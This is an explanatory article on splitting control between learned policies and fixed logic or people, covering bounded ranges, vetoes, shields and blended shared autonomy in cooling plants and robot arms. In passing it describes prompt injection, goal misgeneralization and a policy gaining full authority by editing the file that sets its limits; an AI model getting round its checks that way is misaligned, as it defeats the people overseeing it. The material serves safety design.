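# Limiting a learned policy to part of a decision

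## What it means to control only part of an action

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that comes from training, such as a neural network that runs a cooling plant or a language model agent with access to files and payments. Engineers often want the benefit of such a policy without giving it the whole decision, so they let it determine some parts of each action and leave the rest to a person or to fixed logic. Fixed logic consists of rules and controllers that someone wrote in advance and that do not change with training or with the policy's output. This arrangement is an authority split.

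### Policies, actions and authority

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, a policy is a mapping from states to actions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned policy that ran the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building. Each state was a list of 50 values, mostly sensor measurements, updated every five minutes. Each action was a list of twelve settings, including the target temperature of each chiller, the flow of the condenser water pumps and the number of cooling towers to run. Each setting that can be chosen separately is an action dimension.

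An action in a small cooling system might set three things, a chiller's setpoint, a fan's speed and a valve's position. The setpoint is the water temperature that the chiller's own controller tries to reach. The fan blows office air across a coil, and the valve controls how much of the chilled water flows through the coil. The action (7 °C, 0.6, 0.5) sets the chiller's target to 7 °C, the fan to 60 percent of full speed and the valve to half open. The ranges for these values can come from real and simulated plants. Luo and colleagues allowed chiller setpoints from 40 to 52 °F, about 4 to 11 °C. A test room in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control Algorithms in Building Optimization Testing Framework (BOPTEST)* (2023) has a fan speed between 0 and 1 and must stay between 21 and 24 °C while occupied.

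The policy outputs a proposal, or at most a command. Its authority is the set of values it can cause to be executed, which may be smaller or larger than the set it can command.

The range of actions that equipment can carry out is often smaller than the range a policy can command. *BESTOpt* (2026), a framework for simulating buildings, compares three types of fan. A variable-frequency drive follows its control signal closely, but a constant-speed fan can only be on or off, so it cannot run at 0.6 when commanded to. In the experiments for *Quiver* (2016), which took place in a real building, the embedded controller of an air-supply unit did not accept airflow setpoints from higher-level software if they fell outside its own minimum and maximum.

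More trouble arises when a policy can affect a part of the action it has no permission to set. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes a program's permissions, meaning what it may do directly, from its authority, which includes effects it can bring about through other programs. If Bob may not read a file but Alice may, and Alice sends Bob copies, then Bob has authority to read it. In the cooling system, suppose the policy sets only the water temperature and a thermostat sets the fan speed. If the policy chooses warm water, the room stays hot and the thermostat speeds up the fan, so the policy has changed the fan speed without permission to set it.

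Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, extend the point to maintenance and administration. They define execution authority as the power to cause a particular change of state, and say it can come from several sources, including the ability to update, override or disable a component. On their account, a second component adds no real separation if the first can change its rule, fabricate the inputs it accepts, switch it off or bypass it. For example, a policy that must keep the fan between 0.3 and 0.9 but can edit the file that sets those limits has authority over the full range.

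### The forms a split can take

Each row of the table shows a different way to divide control of the cooling system. The last column gives the resulting authority over one dimension, the fan speed.

| Form of split | Arrangement | Fan speeds the policy can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Separate variables | The policy sets the water temperature; a thermostat sets the fan and the valve | None by command, some indirectly through the thermostat |
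| Bounded range | The policy sets the fan; software cuts its output off at 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Limited correction | The thermostat's output is 0.6; the policy may add or subtract up to 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Veto | While the room is above 24 °C, a check replaces any speed below 0.3 with 0.3 | 0 to 1 in a cool room, 0.3 to 1 in a warm one |
| Blend | A technician's command of 0.8 and the policy's command count half each | 0.4 to 0.9 |
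| Handover | The thermostat takes over at 25 °C and keeps control until the room is back at 23 °C | 0 to 1 before the handover, none by command during it |
| Menu | The policy may call only "one step up", "one step down" or "night mode" | Whatever speeds those operations lead to |

A limited correction is called a residual action. When two commands are blended, the rule that weights them is called arbitration. A shield is a component that derives its veto from a safety specification and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the term to reinforcement learning. For an AI agent, the menu is called a tool interface, the set of functions it can use to act on other systems.

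Only some of the rows, such as the bounded range, give the policy the same authority at all times. In the blend, the executed speed is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × p, where 0.8 is the technician's command and p is the policy's. As p goes from 0 to 1, the executed speed goes from 0.4 to 0.9. If the technician had commanded 0, the range would have been 0 to 0.5. So the limits a blend puts on the policy depend on the person's current command, and those set by a veto or a handover depend on how well the room thermometer works.

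Real plants combine several forms of partial control. Luo and colleagues gave their policy a permitted range for each setting. A fixed heuristic chose how many chillers ran, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the policy's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The building management system checked each action and could modify it. The policy's output took effect only after an operator flipped a switch, and control went back to the old rule-based program if the policy broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Within those limits, the policy used about 9 percent less energy than the rule-based program at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

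Even designs that nominally give the policy full control tend to leave some of it to another controller. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review, concludes that full replacement of the conventional controller is rare; in its example, a low-level controller still adapts the policy's output to the equipment's limits. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google confined its data-centre policy to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, accepting lower energy savings, which still averaged around 30 percent.

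Engineers have long described divided control by level of automation. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels for remotely operated underwater vehicles, from human control to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that this widely influential scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control, when a good design can have much of both. A level also doesn't specify which dimensions of the action the automation controls, so a policy that runs the fan and a policy that runs the chiller could have the same level. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) defines each level by the set of actions available to the automation, which comes close to describing authority directly.

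### The any-policy test

A split protects against a harm if the harm cannot occur no matter which policy fills the learned slot. We can call this the any-policy test. It covers one harm at a time, and we apply it by imagining the worst policy that could fill the slot.

Suppose a learned policy proposes a chiller's water temperature setpoint, and fixed software keeps the setpoint at 4 °C or above. This split prevents ice in the chiller, because the setpoint stays at 4 °C however often the policy proposes −20 °C. But if the policy also controls the fan, it can turn the fan off and let the office get warmer than 24 °C on a summer afternoon, and no limit on the water temperature will prevent that.

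*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) formally defines "strong safety" for a shield, which turns any policy π into another policy, T(π), that runs in its place. A shield has strong safety if, for every policy π, the probability that T(π) ever reaches a bad state is at or below a chosen threshold. A threshold of zero gives the strict test. Although the definition is written for shields, T can also represent a bounded range or a handover.

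The guarantee holds only within a model of the system. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires the model to cover all safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, including uncertainty, and regards provable methods as inapplicable where no such model exists. The 4 °C limit, for example, constrains only the setpoint sent to the chiller, and how closely the water matches that setpoint depends on the accuracy of the chiller's sensor. Luo and colleagues found chiller sensors that read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced water at 43 °F. At a 40 °F limit, the same error would give 38 °F, which is still well above freezing, but a much larger error would make the limit ineffective even if the policy obeyed it.

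The any-policy test could be called paranoid, since it treats a competent policy as if an enemy had written it. Miller and Shapiro make a similar complaint about computer security analysts who assumed that every program was hostile. Those analysts claimed to have proven some protections impossible while programmers were building them, using small trusted programs to restrict untrusted ones. The any-policy test mostly avoids this problem because only the learned slot varies, and the known behaviour of the thermostat, the veto and the limits counts in the split's favour.

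In the cooling plants of Luo and colleagues, fixed code enforced 59 constraints on the actions themselves by discarding every candidate that broke one, so those constraints would have held with any neural network. Another 24 constraints concerned later sensor readings, such as a water temperature some minutes ahead. The code relied on the network's own predictions to enforce these, so a bad network would let violations through. Some violations did occur, as they also did under the rule-based program.

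### Evidence about one policy

Most evidence about learned policies comes from testing a particular policy and finding that it usually behaves well. High reward is the weakest evidence of this kind. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield learned to cross a simulated grid with a reasonable score but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

Longer testing is of limited help when failures are rare. *VESPA* (2026) examined six policies with near-maximal average reward and could not verify any of them as safe over 200 steps, although all six passed a check over 10 steps. For one policy, only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states revealed a violation. A tester who sampled 1,000 starting states in the same way would have roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of seeing it.

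Statistical bounds can show how much assurance a clean test record provides. *CORE-RL* (2026) computes a lower bound on a policy's true average score μ from the observed average μ̂ over N episodes: μ ≥ μ̂ − (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/2N), where scores lie between a and b and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If each episode scores 1 when nothing bad happens and 0 otherwise, then 10,000 episodes without a failure, with a 5 percent chance of error, put the true failure rate below about 1.2 percent. That may be low enough when failure means an office gets too warm, but not when it means a cracked chiller.

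Even that figure is valid only if the test resembles deployment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for inferring safe behaviour from tests: a large enough sample, inputs representative of deployment, and some reason to think that robustness extends beyond the specific items tested. Retraining is a further problem because it changes the policy that was tested. Luo and colleagues retrained their network every day, but the 59 action constraints stayed the same.

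Tests of the particular policy are still needed for anything the split does not guarantee. The any-policy test does not measure whether the policy saves energy, so a split can pass it even if the policy is useless.

### Why a policy chooses badly

Take the fan again, switched off on a hot afternoon. At least five different faults could lie behind that one action.

The policy may lack skill. In early versions of the network that Luo and colleagues trained, the predicted effects of proposed settings often did not depend on the settings, because the rule-based program that generated the historical data had hardly ever varied them. The conditions may also be unfamiliar, such as a heat wave beyond anything in the training data. Krasowski and colleagues cite evidence that learned policies perform poorly in such states. Or the policy may be exploring, trying an uncertain action to learn from it.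 The policy in the two cooling plants explored 5 percent of the time by design, while people were using the buildings.

A fourth possibility is manipulated input, where someone has tampered with the thermometer and the policy is reacting sensibly to a false reading. AI agents face a version of this called prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions in the text of a web page or email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes such text as borrowing the authority of the agent's user.

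Lastly, the objective may be wrong. A reward that depends only on saving energy is highest when everything is off. A policy can also learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. More training may fix a lack of skill, but when the objective is wrong, it can make the policy better at pursuing that objective.

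The cause of a failure matters in testing, because tests in ordinary weather can expose a lack of skill but miss the effects of a heat wave or a tampered thermometer. A limit that passes the any-policy test works regardless of the cause, because it acts on the proposed value and not on the process that produced it. Software that raises every fan speed below 0.3 to 0.3 treats a zero the same way whether it comes from a confused policy, an exploring one or a hijacked one. The any-policy test covers all three, so nobody has to diagnose the fault before the limit works.

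Manipulated input can defeat the fixed logic as well as the policy if both read the same instruments. The veto in the table applies only while the room is above 24 °C. If an attacker makes the shared thermometer show 20 °C, the policy turns the fan off and the veto does not block this. The permanent floor of 0.3 still holds because it does not depend on the thermometer.

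## Giving the policy some variables and holding the others

The most literal way to split authority is by action dimension, with the policy setting some variables and a person or fixed logic setting the rest. Each variable has a single controller, so it is easy to list what the policy can command. It is harder to work out what the policy can cause, because most outcomes depend on several variables at once. This dependence, called coupling, can let a policy make up for mistakes in variables it doesn't control, but it can also make a limit on one variable useless.

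### A person moves the arm and a policy sets its stiffness

*Stiffness Copilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides control of a remotely operated robot arm in this way. The robot follows the operator's hand, but the operator gets no indication of how hard it is pressing. The arm's controller acts like a spring that pulls the robot's hand toward the commanded position. In any one direction, the force on an obstacle is roughly F = k × e, where e is the distance between the commanded and actual positions and k is the stiffness in newtons per metre (N/m). If the robot's hand is stuck 2 cm short of its target, it presses with 6 N at a soft setting of 300 N/m and 60 N at a stiff setting of 3,000 N/m. A soft setting limits the force caused by small position errors, but it makes the arm respond sluggishly.

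The operator commands the pose, meaning the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and the policy sets only the stiffness. Because stiffness can differ by direction, the policy outputs a three-by-three matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are three perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the stiffness along each of them. When the robot wipes a vase, for instance, it can be soft toward the surface and stiff along it. The software runs these steps 90 times a second:

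1. A pretrained vision model processes an image from a camera on the robot's wrist, and a small network turns the result into six numbers.
2. The six numbers fill a triangular matrix L with a positive diagonal, and the policy's output is L multiplied by its own transpose. This product always has positive eigenvalues, so the policy cannot command a spring that pushes the wrong way.
3. Deployment code keeps the directions and maps each eigenvalue λ, which should lie between 0 and 1, to a stiffness of 300 + 2,700λ N/m.
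4. The code smooths the result over time and computes the damping from the stiffness.
5. The arm's controller combines the stiffness with the operator's pose. Rotational stiffness stays at 40 N·m/rad whatever the policy outputs.

To produce training data, one of the researchers performed each task 16 times in a simulator that recorded contact forces. Software estimated how stiff the surroundings were in each direction and labelled the robot's ideal stiffness as low where the surroundings were stiff and high where they were soft.

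Only the lower limit of the 300 to 3,000 N/m range holds for any policy. The form of the output keeps every eigenvalue above 0 but not below 1, and an eigenvalue of 1.2 would give 3,540 N/m. Wang and colleagues clamp the training labels between 0 and 1, but for deployment they describe only the linear map. Clamping the eigenvalues in the deployment code as well would make the upper limit hold for any policy.

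In the user study, 18 people operated the robot with constant low stiffness, constant high stiffness and Stiffness Copilot, in varying order. They tried each of three tasks three times under each condition. An attempt failed if it took more than 60 seconds or triggered the emergency stop. Each cell of the table gives the mean peak contact force, the success rate and the mean time of successful attempts.

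| Task | Constant 300 N/m | Stiffness Copilot | Constant 3,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a vase | 61 N, 76%, 31 s | 59 N, 87%, 25 s | 117 N, 24%, 34 s |
| Inserting a peg | 49 N, 67%, 35 s | 33 N, 81%, 24 s | 81 N, 70%, 22 s |
| Opening a cabinet door | 41 N, 83%, 25 s | 64 N, 70%, 15 s | 101 N, 31%, 19 s |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy is about as safe as low stiffness and as fast as high stiffness. That fits the first two tasks well, but in door opening the peak force was about 55 percent higher than with low stiffness, and fewer attempts succeeded. Participants rated their workload at 39 out of 100 with the policy, against 49 with low stiffness and 52 with high. The conditions also differed in rotational stiffness, which was 10, 40 and 100 N·m/rad respectively, so the policy may not account for the whole difference.

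The high-stiffness condition also roughly tests a bad policy, because a network that always output its maximum would produce the same 3,000 N/m. At that setting, people pressed on the vase about twice as hard and succeeded in about a quarter of attempts. A policy that kept changing the stiffness could do other damage, because stiffening a stretched spring adds energy to it. At a stretch of 2 cm, raising the stiffness from 300 to 3,000 N/m increases the stored energy from 0.06 to 0.6 joules.

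The operator can still cause some harm. If the operator commands a position 20 cm inside a table, the robot presses on it with about 60 N even at its softest setting.

### A person moves the arm and a policy moves the hand

Splitting the variables can also help when a person has too many to control at once. In *NestDex* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an operator guides a robot arm by moving a matching arm, while a learned policy controls the 20 joints of the robot's five-fingered hand. The operator also uses a clutch to set how far the hand should progress through its current skill, such as a grasp. In each control cycle, the hand moves at most one step toward that point. If the operator backs the clutch off, the hand retraces its earlier commands. A vision-language model chooses the skill, but it can switch only when the operator has fully reversed the current one.

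The policy decides how the fingers close, and the operator decides when and how far. A bad policy could still crush a paper cup as the clutch advances. The operator can stop and reverse, but that may be too late to save the cup.

Zhao and colleagues compared this arrangement with AnyTeleop, a system that copies the operator's finger movements from a camera. One operator made 20 attempts at each of six tasks with each system. Every attempt succeeded when the policy moved the fingers. With AnyTeleop, the success rate was 75, 50 and 30 percent on three tasks and zero on the other three, which included picking up tongs and filing paper in a binder. On the bottle task, a successful demonstration took an average of 41 seconds with the policy and 89 with AnyTeleop, including time spent on failed attempts and on collecting data for the finger policy. Because only one operator took part, the study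 can't show how much the benefit varies between people.

The finger policy had to adapt to an arm that someone was moving. It received only the hand's joint positions and efforts, with no camera image. Replaying the recorded finger commands from one successful bottle grasp worked in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 9 of 10 when the policy kept reading the joints and its overlapping predictions were averaged.

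In this project, the split was a way to collect better data. The researchers used the demonstrations to train another policy that controls both the arm and the hand, without an operator or a clutch. Its success rates on four tasks were between 75 and 100 percent.

### A policy sets targets for a cooling plant

In the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues studied, ordinary controllers handle the other part of the action. Most of the policy's settings are targets that these controllers work to reach.

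*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this work as two live field experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout. The experiments were fairly careful, though. At each site, the policy and the old rule-based program ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded data from the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

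Part of the saving came from the coupling between the plant's cooling towers and its chillers. The towers cool the water that carries heat away from the chillers. Making this water colder takes more power in the towers but lets the chillers run more efficiently. The rule-based program kept the water's target temperature constant, whereas the policy tended to choose lower targets, which were associated with lower total power. A policy that controlled only the chillers could not have made this trade-off.

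A fixed heuristic chose the number of running chillers, which also affects power use. At a load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW of cooling), two chillers used more power than one, but at 800 tons they used less. If the heuristic picks the wrong number, the policy can only save power with that number running. Limits on the policy's own settings also caused problems. Some combinations of limits left it with no permitted action, and in other cases the rule-based program took actions that the policy was forbidden to take, until the engineers relaxed the constraints.

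### Targets, gains or motor torques

Robot learning researchers face the same choice when they design an action space, the set of actions available to a policy. A common fixed controller computes the torque τ of each joint's motor as

τ = Kp × (q_target − q) − Kd × q̇

where q is the joint's angle, q̇ is its speed, and the gains Kp and Kd set the stiffness and damping. A policy can output the torque directly, which leaves the controller with nothing to do. It can output only the target angle, or the target and the gains together. Similar controllers take targets for the pose of the robot's hand.

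Several 2019 studies favoured leaving more of the work to the controller. Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma (2019), in *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, trained a simulated arm to hammer, insert a peg and push a block, using two learning algorithms. Policies that set targets for a spring-like controller of the robot's hand learned fastest in all six combinations of task and algorithm. With one algorithm, they learned to hammer in 110,000 steps, compared with 450,000 for policies that set torques. With the other, the torque policies had not learned to push the block after 5 million steps. In these tests, the researchers either switched gravity off for the torque policies or added fixed code to compensate for it. Without that help, the torque policies learned none of the tasks.

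Letting the policy set the stiffness as well helped most in tasks with contact. In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that policies that set the stiffness did best at wiping a table, with a mean force of 28 N, below the robot's 40 N payload. Policies with a well-chosen fixed stiffness learned to open a door faster. In *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti, 2019), a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop. Torque policies failed completely, and fixed gains worked best at a middle value. The best policies set their own gains, softening the leg just before landing and stiffening it to push off.

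Newer results complicate the preference for controlling the robot's hand. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained policies to pick up a block. In simulation, policies succeeded at least 98 percent of the time with each of the four action spaces tested. On the real robot, policies that set joint velocities or small changes in joint angle succeeded in all 12 trials. Policies that set small changes in the hand's pose succeeded in 5, and those that set the hand's velocity in none. Azimi and colleagues suspect that the failures came from the fixed code that converts hand poces into joint angles, because it passes on any mismatch between the simulated and real arms and can command abrupt movements. The 2019 controllers made this conversion differently, so the newer result counts against this kind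 of fixed layer more than against hand-level control in general.

The details of the fixed layer can matter more than its name. In *Same Label, Different Interface*, Sangwan and Zhang (2026) compared two interfaces that both qualify as "joint position" control. The policy's largest output moved a joint's target by about 2 degrees per decision in one interface and 67 to 105 times as far in the other. The learning algorithm and the amount of training were the same. On three simulated assembly tasks, 26 of 30 policies with the smaller range succeeded at least half the time, and none of the 30 with the larger range did.

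A fixed controller may also leave some variables effectively unprotected. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that when a policy controls only the robot's hand, the controller below it must still handle the arm's joints and avoid collisions. Shaw, Abbatematteo and Konidaris (2021), in *RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation*, measured the collisions that occur when it does not. Their policies set the hand's pose and stiffness in a simulated workspace with obstacles that were absent in training. Over 100 episodes of each task, there were 56 collisions in following a path, 61 in opening a door and 93 in pushing a block. When they trained policies with fixed logic that slows any part of the arm as it approaches an obstacle, the counts fell to 25, 5 and 19. The average reward for door opening also fell, from 1,703 to 1,051.

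This logic does not guarantee safety, even though it assumes perfect knowledge of where the obstacles are. The controller trades off collision avoidance against the policy's target, so the policy can still cause a collision.

### How a policy can make up for a held variable

A small calculation shows how much a policy can do with only some of the variables. Let u and v be the errors in two variables, meaning how far each is from its best value, and let the cost be

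u² + v² + 2cuv

where c, between −1 and 1, measures the coupling. The policy sets u, and v is held at some error that the policy cannot change. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to u, 2u + 2cv, equals zero. The best response is therefore u = −cv. Substituting this gives c²v² + v² − 2c²v², so the remaining cost is (1 − c²)v².

With c = 0.9 and v = 2, the policy should choose u = −1.8, which reduces the cost to 0.76 from the 4 it would be at u = 0. So a policy that controls only one variable can remove 81 percent of the cost of an error in the other by moving its own variable away from the value that would otherwise be best. With c = 0.5 it can only reduce the cost to 3, and with no coupling it can't reduce the cost at all.

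The same coupling raises the cost of a wrong response. If the policy gets the sign of v wrong and sets u = +1.8, the cost is 3.24 + 4 + 6.48 = 13.72, more than three times the cost of doing nothing.

Luo and colleagues saw this kind of compensation with the miscalibrated chiller sensor, which made the water 2 °F colder than the setpoint. The supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F, so the policy learned to choose a setpoint of 47 °F, which avoided unnecessary cooling. This works only while the error stays the same. If a technician recalibrated the sensor, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F, above the limit, until the policy adjusted.

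### When a limit on one variable bounds an outcome

Coupling also determines whether a limit protects anything. Suppose two heaters share a circuit that must carry less than 10 amps. A thermostat runs the first heater, which draws a current x of up to 8 amps. A policy runs the second, and software caps its current y at 5 amps. The cap is half the circuit's limit, but the heaters can still draw 8 + 5 = 13 amps together. The split therefore fails the any-policy test for an overloaded circuit, even though the policy never exceeds its cap.

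A fixed cap on y would have to be below 2 amps to work. Software could instead keep y below 10 − x, which would allow the policy almost 7 amps while the first heater draws 3. This works only if the software measures x accurately and reacts quickly. If the first heater jumps to 8 amps before the software responds, the total could reach almost 15 amps.

A limit on one variable guarantees an acceptable outcome only if the outcome is acceptable for every value the limit permits, combined with every value the other variables can take. Those include values the policy can cause indirectly, as when it makes a room warm and the thermostat speeds up the fan. The condition is easy to meet when the outcome depends only on the limited variable. This is nearly true of the 4 °C minimum on a chiller's setpoint, with sensor error as the exception. When the outcome also depends on other variables, something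 reliable has to keep them within known bounds.

The condition is harder to meet when variables are multiplied together. A maximum stiffness of 3,000 N/m doesn't limit the force of the robot's spring unless the distance to the commanded position is also limited. To keep that force under 40 N at full stiffness, the distance would have to stay below about 1.3 cm. Bogdanovic and colleagues noticed a related problem with policies that set both targets and gains. A policy can produce the same torque with a nearby target and a high gain or with a distant target and a low gain, so a cap on the gain alone would not limit the torque. They added a reward term that discouraged targets the joint could not reach, which makes distant targets less likely but doesn't rule them out.

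It is often simpler to limit the quantity that the variables jointly determine. Sangwan and Zhang's simulations capped every torque as the last step before the motors, at 87 N·m for four of the joints and 12 N·m for the other three. These caps held for every policy, including those whose outputs moved the targets about a hundred times too far. They limit the torque that the motors apply, but whether that torque is safe depends on what the arm touches. At half a metre from the joint, 87 N·m produces a push of 174 N.

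## Blending a policy's commands with a person's

Sometimes a person and a policy both need to command the same variable. When someone uses a joystick to guide a robot arm toward a cup, for example, the person and a policy that helps with the approach both have to set the direction of the hand. In shared autonomy, software combines the two commands into one. This often makes the task easier, but the combined command can be worse than either original, and the policy's share of it may depend on the policy's own output.

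### Goals, proposals and weights

*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a framework for shared control in navigation, divides the problem into three parts: estimating what the person intends, planning how to get there, and blending the plan with the person's command. The usual blending formula comes from *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), which followed the same researchers' *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*:

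executed command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × policy's command

The weight α is 0 when the person has full control and 1 when the policy does. If the person commands the robot's hand to move left at 10 cm/s, the policy commands it to move forward at 10 cm/s, and α is 0.3, the hand moves left at 7 cm/s and forward at 3 cm/s. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) notes that computing α is usually the hard part, because it depends on the task, the person and the policy's uncertainty.

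Many systems base α on their confidence in their estimate of the person's goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) estimates the goal with Bayes' rule. At first, every possible goal is equally likely. After each command, the software multiplies each goal's probability by exp(−10 × cost) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The cost is 0.7 times the angle between the command and the direct line to that goal, plus 0.3 times the relative error in the command's size.

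Suppose there are two cups, and the person's command points 0.1 radians (6°) away from the first and 0.5 radians (29°) away from the second. If the command's size is ideal for both cups, the costs are 0.07 and 0.35. The first cup is then e^2.8, or about 16, times as likely as the second, with a probability of 94 percent. The software also smooths the probabilities over time, so its actual estimate changes more slowly.

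On 194 recorded cursor movements, this method identified the right goal 74.6 percent of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2 percent after half and 98.7 percent after three quarters. Strong help at the start would therefore often steer toward the wrong goal. In the user study by Farhadi and colleagues, α averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer.

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) bases the weights on how uncertain the person's goal is. The method computes the entropy of the goal probabilities and scales it so that 1 means all goals are equally likely and 0 means one is certain. The scaled entropy is the weight on the person's command, and the pull toward the goals gets the rest. If one of six items has a probability of 90 percent and each of the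 others 2 percent, the person's command gets a weight of about 0.27 and the pull toward the goals about 0.73.

### Overriding only poor commands

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed an alternative that doesn't average commands and doesn't need a list of goals. A neural network estimates the value of each available action, meaning the total future reward it expects, from the situation and the person's command. The software discards the actions with low values and executes whichever remaining action is closest to the command. An action a remains if

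Q′(a) ≥ (1 − t) × Q′(best)

where Q′ is the action's value minus the value of the worst action, and t, between 0 and 1, is the tolerance for poor commands. If the best action scores 10 and t is 0.6, the software accepts any command that scores at least 4 and replaces the others. The tolerance applies to how bad the person's command is, and it does not limit how far the replacement can be from that command.

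Twelve people tried this with t = 0.6 in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The policy could not observe where the flags were, so it had to infer the landing site from the player's commands. Every player landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the policy than alone. The player and policy together also succeeded more often than the policy alone, but they crashed more often.

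In one test, a simulated player chose good actions but was slow to change them. Alone, it succeeded in 15 percent of games and crashed in 75 percent. With the policy's help, it succeeded in 29 percent and crashed in 19 percent. The policy alone crashed in only 16 percent of games but succeeded in just 3 percent, because it had no information about where to land.

In a second study, four people landed a real quadrotor while pointing its camera at a chosen object. Here Reddy and colleagues set t to 1 while the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise. This was really a handover, because the person had full control while pressing a key and the policy had full control the rest of the time.

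The rule fails the any-policy test whenever t is below 1. A bad network could give a dangerous action the highest value and every other action the same low value. The software would then execute the dangerous action whatever the person commanded.

### Blending to collect training data

In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) use blending to train a policy that will eventually work alone. Robot policies often learn from corrections. A person watches the policy run and intervenes when it goes wrong, and the recording becomes training data. In a standard method called HG-DAgger, the person has full control during a correction, while in BlenDAgger the policy keeps a share of the control.

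The software computes α separately for horizontal motion, height and rotation, because people rarely control all of them at once. A person can therefore correct the hand's sideways motion while the policy continues to lower it. Each α depends on three quantities:

- Similarity, S, is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
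- Confidence, C, is between 0 and 1 and is high when the robot's observations resemble the policy's training data.
- Input strength, M, is between 0 and 1 and measures how hard the person is pushing.

The software puts S and C through the same function and multiplies the results:

f(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (w − M − 0.5)))

target α = f(S) × f(C)

If the person pushes gently in the same direction as the policy's command, with S = 1, C = 0.9 and M = 0.2, then f(S) is 0.95 and f(C) is 0.88, so the target is about 0.84. If the person pushes gently in the opposite direction, f(S) is 1/(1 + e^17) and the target is nearly 0. A full-strength push also brings the target close to 0, even if it is in the same direction as the policy's command.

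To avoid sudden changes, the software sets α to the average of its previous value and the target. An opposing command makes the target 0, so α halves at each step, from 0.84 to 0.42, 0.21 and about 0.1.

The similarity in this formula compares the directions of the commands but not their speeds, so the hand can move much faster than the person intends. Suppose the person moves the hand at a fifth of full speed, and the policy commands full speed in the same direction. With α at 0.84, the hand moves at 0.16 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 1 = 0.87 of full speed, more than four times as fast as the person intended. The person can counter this, but only after the hand has started to speed up.

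Smith and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, and two of the researchers provided corrections over five rounds. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded without help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds (real robot) | 15% | 50% |
| Putting a can in a cupboard (real robot) | 40% | 70% |
| Preparing coffee (simulation) | 19% | 27% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulation) | 5% | 12% |
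| Picking up and placing an object (simulation) | about 90% | about 90% |

The results for the real robot come from only 20 attempts per policy, but BlenDAgger was ahead in every round on both real tasks.

Fourteen people with little robotics experience then corrected the real robot using both methods. They finished successful attempts faster with BlenDAgger and spent less time intervening. Their workload did not clearly differ between the methods, and they did not rate the robot's motion as smoother with BlenDAgger. In three of four comparisons, policies trained on their corrections did better when those corrections were made with BlenDAgger, but they improved less than policies trained on the researchers' corrections.

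### Better performance and the wish for control

Other studies measure how blending helps the person while the robot is in use. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several blending rules using a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Fourteen people used a gamepad to help the model with two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also did two tasks with a real robot. The model had full control whenever they gave no input.

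| Rule while the person gives input | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, no person | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone, no policy | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend, α = 0.5 | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Blend weighted by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Person takes over completely | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, the equal blend was no better than having no policy. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one task required people to push against the policy for a long time. An equal blend cancels out equal and opposite commands, so the robot stops. On the real robot, letting the person take over completely had the highest success rate. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining a policy that does the routine work with a person who can intervene, whether or not software averages their commands.

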